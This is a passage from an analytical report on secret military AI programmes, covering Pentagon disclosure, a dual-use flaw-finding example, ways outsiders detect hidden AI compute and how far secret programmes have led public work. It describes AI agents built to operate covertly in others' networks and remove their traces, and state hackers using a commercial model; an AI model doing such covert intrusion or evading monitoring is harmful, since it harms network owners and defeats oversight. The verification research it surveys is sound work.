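The two figures from Denford and colleagues come from the same search, yet the Pentagon's maximum is more than twelve times what all agencies had committed. Their method would miss a contract for "target recognition" that never mentioned AI, but would count the full value of a broad contract that mentioned AI once. Offensive work can therefore go uncounted without any official hiding it, simply because the contract description says "autonomy" or "cyber operations" instead of AI.

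### One flaw report, two uses

Suppose a program opens picture files that each contain a caption and a number giving the caption's length. The program copies that many characters into a space that holds 256. An AI model reads the program's code and finds that the program never checks this length. The model then makes a picture file with a caption of 5,000 characters. When the program opens the file, it writes past the end of the space and crashes. The model reports the faulty line, explains the error and attaches the file as proof.

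The program's maintainer can use this report to add a line of code that rejects long captions, then reopen the file to confirm that the program no longer crashes. An attacker can use the same report to work out which part of memory the extra characters overwrite. On a poorly protected computer, the attacker might replace some of those characters with instructions that take control of the machine, and send the picture to someone in a foreign ministry.

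The model did the same work in both cases. Someone with its weights, the request and the report would know that it could find flaws, but not whether its owner meant to repair them. What the owner did next would be better evidence, because a defender normally tells the program's maintainers about the flaws, while an attacker has good reason to keep quiet. But if nobody tells the maintainers, outsiders usually don't know that there was a report.

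The software around a model can reveal more about its purpose. The Army wanted ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to operate in other people's networks, report back as little as possible and remove themselves afterwards, which are features a repair tool would be unlikely to need. But an outsider would have to see the complete tool, because the model inside it might be the same one that a bank uses to check its own code.

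Military hardware is often easier to interpret than AI work. A long-range missile needs a large motor and usually test flights, which other countries can track, and its body and warhead leave little doubt about its purpose. A uranium enrichment plant is a closer comparison, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. But an inspector can measure a sample to tell which it is. In the uranium used by most power reactors, less than 5% is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while in weapons the figure is typically about 90%. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure a model's purpose from its weights, and a data centre's power use and chips indicate how much computing it can do, but not what the computing is for.

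The EU AI Act's military exclusion has the same problem, because it depends on how people use a system, and examining the software alone doesn't always show that.

### The Pentagon AI office's website

Public information can also disappear without a new law or formal classification. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven's main software, became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil.

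By late November, the new site's leadership page listed only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials and described the office's priorities and structure, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven programme and did not describe the office's current organisation. In August, DefenseScoop had reported Colonel Molly Solsbury's appointment as Maven's director, but an anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

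The Pentagon did not explain the removals. The office was still redesigning its site, and vacant jobs have no names to list, so the removals may be innocent. But that wouldn't explain why spokespeople declined to say who was in charge of Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Companies, legislators and soldiers need to know whom to hold responsible when the software fails.

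The Pentagon has also become less forthcoming about autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2019 it disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review its policy sets for some autonomous systems. In 2023 it would not confirm whether this was still true, saying it could not comment on "individual weapons systems". That was a poor reason, since saying whether there had been any reviews would not have identified a weapon. In 2025 Congress began requiring the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives the policy, but those reports go to legislators rather than the public.

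### The case for secrecy and the critics' answer

Executive Order 13526 says that national defence has always required some secrecy to protect citizens, democratic institutions and relations with other countries. The practical argument for secrecy is strong for offensive AI, because if the Army announced which software flaw its agent used, the target could repair it. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the more general point that information with too little protection can expose a capability or a plan to an adversary.

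The same fact can be useful to both citizens and enemies. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather but 30% of the time in snow, according to the Brennan Center. Legislators could use those figures to argue for better testing and human checks, and an enemy commander could use them to choose to move tanks when it snows.

Critics reply that the Pentagon hides far more than this argument justifies. Toh and Ayoub write that Congress and the public often can't see even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe and effective. The Brennan Center wants Congress to make the Pentagon explain how it uses AI, what it spends and which failures it knows about. Much of that could be disclosed in general terms. An enemy can't use a total budget or the name of the officer in charge of Maven to hide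 a tank.

The order itself partly supports the critics. It forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. It also forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it. But the rule about doubt doesn't give anyone a right to challenge a decision in court, and outsiders can't easily show that a document is merely embarrassing when they can't read it.

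The Pentagon's leaders also concede that the classification system works badly. In an October 2026 memo that Lawrence describes, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that "dysfunction" in classification procedures led to incorrect decisions and kept data from people who needed it. He also blamed the procedures for delaying the release of important information and eroding public trust. An Air Force notice in August had described frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

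Feinberg's remedy is to test AI tools that help classify information, with a first small deployment due within six months. Wallin thought such tools could reduce mistakes but might also make mistakes faster. The tools could lead to the release of some documents that officials have classified by habit, but they would not change the exemption from the public AI inventory or require the Super Intelligence Office to list its staff on its website again.

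## What can outsiders detect, and how much does finding nothing prove?

Officials can classify a budget line or a test result, but a large AI project also needs buildings, electricity, chips and staff, which leave traces outside government files. Most research on finding those traces comes from people who want treaties to limit AI, so it focuses on whether a state could secretly train a very large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors would not intrude on smaller work. Much offensive AI work is probably too small to meet that threshold.

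What outsiders can find also depends on who they are. Anyone can buy satellite images. A government can also send spies abroad and read electricity meters in its own country, and a future treaty might let inspectors into the laboratories.

### How much power a project needs

Researchers usually measure AI projects in H100s, after an Nvidia chip for data centres. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a server with eight of them has a rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Multiplication gives the scale of two very different projects:

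- 100,000 chips × 1.28 kilowatts = about 130 megawatts
- 100 chips × 1.28 kilowatts = about 0.13 megawatts

The larger cluster uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes, and the smaller one uses about as much as 100. Cooling adds to both figures, and newer chips need less power for the same work, but the ratio stays close to a thousand to one.

Training a frontier model from scratch takes a very large cluster. Adapting an existing model for attack takes a much shorter round of training, for example on working exploits, because another developer has already trained the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the first long stage of training tends to need the most compute. A hundred chips might be plenty for the adaptation, and the room that holds them may look from outside like an ordinary office server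 room.

Running a finished model can take even fewer chips. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a cybersecurity director puts the minimum for a frontier-level system at eight to sixteen chips, or 72 or more for designs that divide the work among many specialised parts. Sixteen H100 chips use about 20 kilowatts, not counting cooling. The hackers Anthropic caught needed no AI chips of their own because they used Claude on Anthropic's computers.

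### Satellite and infrared images

From above, an AI data centre can look much like a warehouse. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists three features that together distinguish the two: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a permit. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

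The researchers then identify the cooling equipment and count its fans, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat that it has to remove. For one Google building in Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's checks suggest that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

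On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, has looked mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

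Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the data centre company Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35 by April 2025. In both cases the observers had an address and a claim to check, but they would rarely have either for a secret programme.

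Outward signs fade quickly as a site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what outsiders might notice at sites of several sizes, assuming that the owner isn't trying to hide anything. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the power calculation above and, for the largest size, Epoch AI's list of features.

| H100s | Power before cooling | What a satellite image might show |
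|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large halls, a substation, rows of generators and cooling units |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is trying to hide it. Scher and Thiergart had earlier suggested that a search for buildings might work for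 sites with more than 50,000 chips.

Infrared images record heat, which can show whether a finished building is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres and said it revealed activity inside a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The data centre belonged to a bitcoin mining company, so an analyst who assumed that every hot data centre was an AI site would have been wrong.

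Analysts can also find the right building and misjudge its capacity. Epoch AI once calculated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin could use 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. The researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Analysts could also underestimate a building, since Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

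For offensive AI, the biggest gap is that images don't show the chips or the people who use them. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company uses a data centre, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are often secret. A classified project could run unnoticed in a building that analysts have photographed dozens of times.

### The underwater case

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice. The case is extreme but has some precedent. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates underwater data centres commercially.

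Teague and colleagues found that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat of a working underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water. Sound travels better, and a floating sensor might pick up the steady hum of electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, though it would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so detecting the hum would not prove that a data centre was there. Ordinary cameras and radar can't detect a site at the depths of today's commercial ones.

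Outsiders can see people building a data center at sea. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables that such a site would need. The hulls would probably have to come from a few large shipyards. Repairs would attract attention as well, because technicians would need a ship even to reseat a cable. They could be frequent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

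The study concludes that outsiders would be much more likely to detect an underwater site during construction or maintenance than during undisturbed operation. It also concludes that a state with something to hide would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building on land. Land sites are also easier to detect during construction, so observers who start looking afterward have missed some of the best evidence. A small project may not have needed any construction.

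### Electricity records

AI chips in steady use draw power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. Parshall examined whether American utilities could use this difference to find clusters of only 16 chips. Such a cluster would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, the same as about 20 homes. It would be easy to spot if it had its own meter, because only six of the 796 larger buildings in a sample had nearly constant power use.

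Utilities have already found hidden users of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with what the downstream meters recorded, and looked for thieves where the two figures didn't match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

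This result is encouraging for a government that wants to enforce rules at home, but much less so for a foreign rival or a journalist. Parshall's method depends on trustworthy measurements from the grid and from customers' meters, which outsiders don't have, and it leaves out sites that generate their own power. It would also be little help in detecting the government's own programmes, because the government could tell the utility to ignore them.

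Many other businesses use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten mention refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, enough for nearly 80 clusters of 100,000 H100s. An AI project drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

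If inspectors already know where a data centre is, a good power meter might show what kind of work it does. Chips that train a large model together alternate about once a second between heavy calculation, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Chips that answer users' requests have no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

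Those figures come from simulated data, since Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility of this kind. Other equipment with a similar cycle can set off the alarm. The program classified five minutes of data at a time, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, an inspector who acted on every alarm would respond to about three false ones a day from each innocent site. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone is training a model, not what the model is for.

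### Chip sales and smuggling records

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could in principle count each new chip and follow it to its data centre. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, nobody had tracked these chips centrally, and millions were already in use.

Public estimates give some idea of how many AI chips outsiders can't trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2025 figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these with further work, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

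They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a million chips would be ten times the size of the large cluster in the power calculation. It doesn't rule out small projects at all, since a million chips could supply 10,000 projects with 100 chips each. An armed force may not need untraced chips anyway, because it can buy chips openly, and the sales record will show who owns them but not what they are for.

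Smuggling records have a similar weakness. A seizure or prosecution shows that someone tried to get chips past export controls, and it may identify a buyer. But American rules keep the best chips out of many countries, so a commercial company there might also turn to smugglers. The records also cover only those who were caught. Sales figures can easily raise a false alarm, because chips in a reseller's warehouse can leave the same gap in the accounts as chips in a secret military cluster.

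### Budgets, job advertisements and research papers

Documents are a poor guide to how much computing a project does, but they show its purpose better than any image or meter reading. No satellite could have shown that the US Army wanted ECHOTRIBBLE mainly for offence. Documents don't reveal secret contracts or work that an agency's own staff do with equipment they already have. False alarms usually come from ambiguous wording, such as that in the Anhui notice.

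Job advertisements can also show roughly how fast a project is growing. They are most useful for tracking start-ups such as Twenty, which have to recruit strangers. An intelligence agency can move ten people from another team without advertising. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work.

Outsiders can also look for specialists who stop publishing. If several in one field stop at about the same time, they may have joined a secret project. This sign was probably more useful when most AI researchers published their work. The leading companies now keep so much of their research private that someone who stops publishing may simply have taken a job at one of them.

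### Whistleblowers and spies

An insider can reveal a project of any size, and may know what it is for. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are keeping an AI agreement. Three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three use security features in chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and public information less robust, and would use them only as supplements.

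Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and states could set them up quickly. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well staff can lie. Spies don't need the other state's permission, but third parties find it hard to check what an intelligence agency says it has learned.

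The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 90% with 230 people and just under 10% with ten. Real insiders are not independent, since they were all screened by the same employer and face prison under the same law, so the estimate for a large project is probably too high. Because of secrecy rules, many of the 230 would also not know enough to reveal anything important.

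Insiders' accounts can also be wrong. An engineer who has seen one part of a project may guess badly about the rest, and some sources have a grudge or want to mislead. On a ten-person project, there may be nobody else to confirm a lone source's account.

Small projects may be easier to detect once someone uses the tools they produce. AI companies and victims have caught state hackers, but only once an attack was under way, and the traces may not show who built the tools.

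### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a secret programme exists, judged before anyone looks. Let *d* be the chance that a search would find it if it does exist. If the search never gives false alarms, the probability that the programme exists after the search has found nothing is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

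The numerator of this fraction is the probability that the programme exists and the search misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no programme exists.

If a programme is as likely to exist as not (*p* = 0.5), 500 of 1,000 cases will have one. Searches with *d* = 0.9 find 450 of these programmes and miss 50. They also find nothing in the 500 cases without a programme, so 50 of the 550 empty searches, or about 9%, have missed a programme. Searches with *d* = 0.1 find only 50 programmes and miss 450, so about 47% of the 950 empty searches have missed one.

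The good search has reduced the probability from 50% to 9%. The poor one has reduced it from 50% to 47%, so anyone who treats its silence as reassuring is making a mistake. The starting point matters too:

| Probability before the search | After finding nothing, *d* = 0.9 | After finding nothing, *d* = 0.5 | After finding nothing, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |
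| 90% | 47% | 82% | 89% |

Someone who was 90% sure that a laboratory was doing offensive AI work should be 47% sure after a thorough search finds nothing. Someone who began undecided should also end up at 47% after a weak search finds nothing. Two reasonable people can therefore look at the same satellite images, see no sign of the work, and still disagree about whether it exists.

*d* is probably high for a new data centre with 100,000 chips, because it needs land, a grid connection, chips and hundreds of workers, and outsiders could notice any of these. When a small team adapts an open-weight model in an existing office, *d* is low for every method except a leak, and a small team has few people who could leak.

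Parshall's figures for random inspections show how far *d* can fall. To train a fairly large model, an American group that broke the rules might need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 premises could house such a site. Roughly 2,650 inspections a year for two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130, provided that inspectors always recognised what they saw. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. But if a project needed only one site, the same two years of inspections would have about a 2% chance of finding it. With *p* = 0.5, finding nothing would then lower the probability only to about 49.5%.

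Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent searches, each with a 10% chance of finding a project, would together have a 27% chance. But satellites, power records and chip counts all miss a small project because of its size, so finding nothing with all three may be little stronger as evidence than finding nothing with one.

Rare false alarms barely change how much finding nothing proves, but they matter a great deal when a search does find something. Suppose that one of 1,000 known data centres is secretly training a model, and inspectors test each centre once with a method as good as the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated. They would get about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An alarm from a power meter is therefore a reason to investigate further, but weak grounds for accusing a government.

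### Why *p* and *d* are guesses

The formula is exact, but nobody can measure its inputs. Calculating *p* would require knowing how often states in similar positions have had such programmes, including undiscovered ones. People usually estimate it from motives and opportunities instead, so someone who believes that every great power must have such a programme will start near the bottom row of the table.

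Researchers can at least test *d*, but mostly on sites they already know about, whose owners weren't hiding them. The test behind the 10-megawatt limit included only four sites smaller than that. Epoch AI's 46% is the share of the world's AI capacity that one group has listed. It isn't a value of *d* either, and it is little help in estimating the chance of finding a site whose owner wants to keep it secret.

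The value of *d* also changes over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. A cluster of 10,000 is near the smallest that satellites reliably find, and a cluster of 1,000 is well below that limit. A search that found nothing would therefore have been weaker evidence in 2024 than in 2022 that no one had trained a model of that ability.

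How much finding nothing proves also depends on how people define the programme. Finding no hidden giant data centre is fairly good evidence that a state hasn't built one to train its own frontier model. It is weaker evidence that the state has no secret frontier model, because it could have trained one in a known data centre. It provides almost no evidence about whether an agency has adapted somebody else's model to break into networks.

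Intelligence agencies probably have a higher *d* than anyone who works from public sources, but they don't announce everything they find. If an agency says nothing about a rival's programme, it may have found nothing, or it may be protecting a source. Outsiders can't tell which, so the agency's silence gives them weaker evidence that the programme doesn't exist than an empty search gives the agency.

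## How far ahead of public knowledge have secret programmes been?

Outsiders can't compare a secret AI system with the best public one of the same date, but they can make this kind of comparison for some older programmes, because the dates of both the secret and the public work are now known. Four of the six cases in the table involve GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or its American counterpart, the NSA. Both employ mathematicians to make and break codes.

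| Secret work | Date | Public or rival equivalent | Lead | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ: idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | Nearly six and a half years | GCHQ released papers in December 1997 |
| GCHQ: the method now called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | Nearly three and a half years | The same release |
| IBM and the NSA: differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | A designer's article in 1994 |
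| United States: atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | Four years | Inference and spies from 1942, Hiroshima in 1945 |
| Soviet Union: expanded biological weapons programme | 1971–72 | None in the West | Not measurable | Defectors from 1989, a newspaper in 1994 |
| NSA: quantum computer | Before 2014 | Open laboratories were level | None visible | A leak, reported in January 2014 |

### Public-key cryptography

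In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to distribute the secret keys that two parties needed before they could exchange coded messages. Cryptographers assumed that the parties had to share some secret. James Ellis of GCHQ changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In the method it described, the person receiving the call adds noise to the line and can subtract it afterwards, while an eavesdropper hears only the mixture. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea of doing the same with ordinary ciphers came to him in bed one night, and that he proved it possible in a few minutes.

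His proof relied on impossibly large tables. Clifford Cocks, a young colleague, found a practical method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message, written as a number M, to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder.

For example, if P = 5 and Q = 7, then N = 35. To send the message 2, the sender computes 2³⁵, divides it by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient, who knows P and Q, can work out that the decoding powers are 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18³ by 5, so the message was 2. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes, which is easy for 35 but impractical for a number hundreds of digits long. RSA, which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1977, differs mainly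 in letting the recipient choose the power that the sender uses.

GCHQ's lead was shorter for a third discovery, a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Malcolm Williamson wrote it up in August 1976, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method that November. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, so the lead was probably longer than three months.

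Some historians wanted better proof of these dates. Campbell (1999) reported in *Going to war over prime numbers* that GCHQ's security branch would not provide the original papers, so someone could have altered the electronic versions. But Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted that the claim was probably correct in substance.

GCHQ made little use of its lead. Williamson wrote in 1976 that "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, which an academic could have sought from anyone in the world. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood the importance of its mathematics, because soldiers rarely need to exchange messages with strangers. Its cryptographers did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. By Ellis's own account, they also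 did not think of the first "knapsack" schemes, a different kind of public-key cryptography that academics published in 1977.

Others doing secret work didn't benefit much either. A leading American designer of systems for checking arms-control treaties told Campbell that he first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American*. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site used RSA. GCHQ had been years ahead in theory, but the engineers who needed the method learned it from public sources.

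### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the IBM team had already known about a powerful attack on ciphers, which it called the "T attack".

The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the key into a message with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The same key goes into both messages, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them:

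(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference between two messages part of the way through the cipher without knowing the key. DES then looks up the mixed bits in fixed tables, which produce some output differences more often than others. In one table, a certain input difference can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and a quarter of the input pairs with that difference produce the same one. With enough pairs, an attacker can use such patterns to work out parts of the key.

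IBM chose the tables so that the attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM kept its reasons for the design quiet after discussions with the NSA. Publishing those reasons would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Outsiders came close to finding the attack in 1988, and the cryptographer Sean Murphy published it in 1990.

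Coppersmith had a motive for telling this story, because he had helped design DES and wanted to dispel suspicions that it contained a hidden weakness. But the cipher's design supports his account. Researchers had worked out several of the design rules by examining its tables, and those rules make sense as a defence against this attack.

Of these cases, DES is the best evidence that a long lead can survive outside scrutiny. Many cryptanalysts tried to break the published cipher from 1977 on, but it took them 13 years to publish the attack. A company and an agency shared this lead, and Coppersmith doesn't say which of them found the attack first.

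### The atomic bomb

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed during the Second World War that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. The New York Review of Books told the story in a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

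Flyorov could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not how far it had got. Spies supplied that information. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible, and in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs described the American plutonium bomb in detail. It is unclear from Holloway's evidence whether Flyorov's letter alone would have persuaded Stalin.

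Stolen designs did not remove the American lead. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, almost exactly four years after the American one, partly because the Soviet team had very little uranium. The team also had to check everything Fuchs had reported in case some of it was wrong. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, so some of the four-year gap was due to his late decision rather than the difficulty of catching up.

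### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders decided in 1971–72 to greatly expand their biological weapons programme, around the time they signed the treaty banning such weapons. Part of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a large pharmaceutical organisation that served as civilian cover. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the purpose of their work. Officials had a cover story ready for each secret activity, such as describing work on a dangerous virus as vaccine research.

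Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek defected in 1992 and writes in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat. A British newspaper made Pasechnik's story public in 1994, more than 20 years after the expansion began.

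Such a long concealment doesn't prove a scientific lead. A hidden programme can be much larger than outsiders think and still depend on their discoveries. The Soviet Union was ahead in offensive work because Britain had closed its offensive programme in the 1950s and the United States had done the same in 1969, but it was trying to catch up in the underlying biology. Western scientists had developed and openly published ways to recombine DNA, and their work prompted the Soviet government to invest in the field.

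The defectors came from the civilian part of the programme. Zilinskas adds that the defence ministry's part, which was larger and more important, remained unknown in the open literature.

### The NSA's quantum computer

For years, physicists wondered whether the NSA was secretly ahead in quantum computing, which could break much of the encryption on the internet. *NSA seeks to build quantum computer* (Rich and Gellman, 2014) reported, based on files leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency's work was part of a $79.7 million research programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets" and that some of it took place in large shielded rooms.

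The files suggest that the NSA was no closer to building a useful quantum computer than anyone else. It appeared to regard itself as level with laboratories sponsored by the European Union and the Swiss government. In the leaked budget, the NSA (2014) described basic research to find out "if, and how" such a machine could be built. Its next step was to control two qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A machine that could break codes would need hundreds or thousands more.

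Snowden may not have seen the agency's most closely guarded project, but a working machine elsewhere in the agency would make the "if" in the budget hard to explain.

### Why famous cases mislead

A secret programme usually becomes famous only if it achieved something and somebody later revealed it. Few people write books about programmes that failed, and the agencies that ran them have no reason to announce the failure. Anyone who estimates the typical lead from the famous cases will therefore get a number that is too high.

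The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it excludes every lead that is still secret. Ellis wrote that agencies normally allow disclosure only once secrecy clearly brings no further benefit. The secrets that stay useful longest should therefore come out last, if at all. Officials' claims cannot fill this gap without records to support them. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, said the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell found that nobody had ever substantiated this.

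The leaked NSA budget is better evidence than a celebrated discovery, because an agency budgets for projects before it knows which will succeed. But journalists still chose which projects to write about. The cases prove that leads of several years are possible, but can't show how common they are.

### Can a state be far ahead in frontier AI?

The work of Ellis, Cocks and the IBM team required only a few mathematicians and little equipment. Building a frontier model is more like building the atomic bomb, because knowing the method is of little use without the industrial plant. Governments controlled the bomb plants in the 1940s, whereas companies own most of the data centres used to build frontier models today.

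*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the performance of known AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Such data would not include secret government machines, and governments can also rent machines from companies. But the secret machines would need enormous computing power to outweigh the companies' share, and the owner of a very large cluster would know that a government was renting it.

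American companies pay for nearly all of their own AI research. The Pentagon uses commercial models on its secret networks, which suggests that it has nothing much better.

The pace of commercial work makes a long lead harder still. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A state with no frontier laboratory can download a model only a few months behind the best closed ones. To stay two years ahead, a government laboratory would have to keep advancing faster than several companies that have more chips.

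The best reply is that a government could secretly get ahead of the public without building better models than the companies. It could get a model from one of them by contract, by law or by theft, and forbid the company to release it. The lead would still come from the company, and its size would depend on how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones.

### Estimates of the gap between internal and public models

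*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that a company uses internally and also sells to the public from models it has not released. Only the unreleased models can give the company a secret lead in ability, even if it uses both kinds for sensitive work. The paper warns that the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

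Public estimates of the gap measure different things:

| Model or period | What the estimate measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | From the end of its first long stage of training to its release | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | From early internal work to its release | At least 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | From internal use to published test results | 1 month |
| Early 2026 | Value of everything an insider knows | About 2.5 months |
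| Anthropic, February to September 2026 | Average difference in ability between its internal and public models | About 5 index points |

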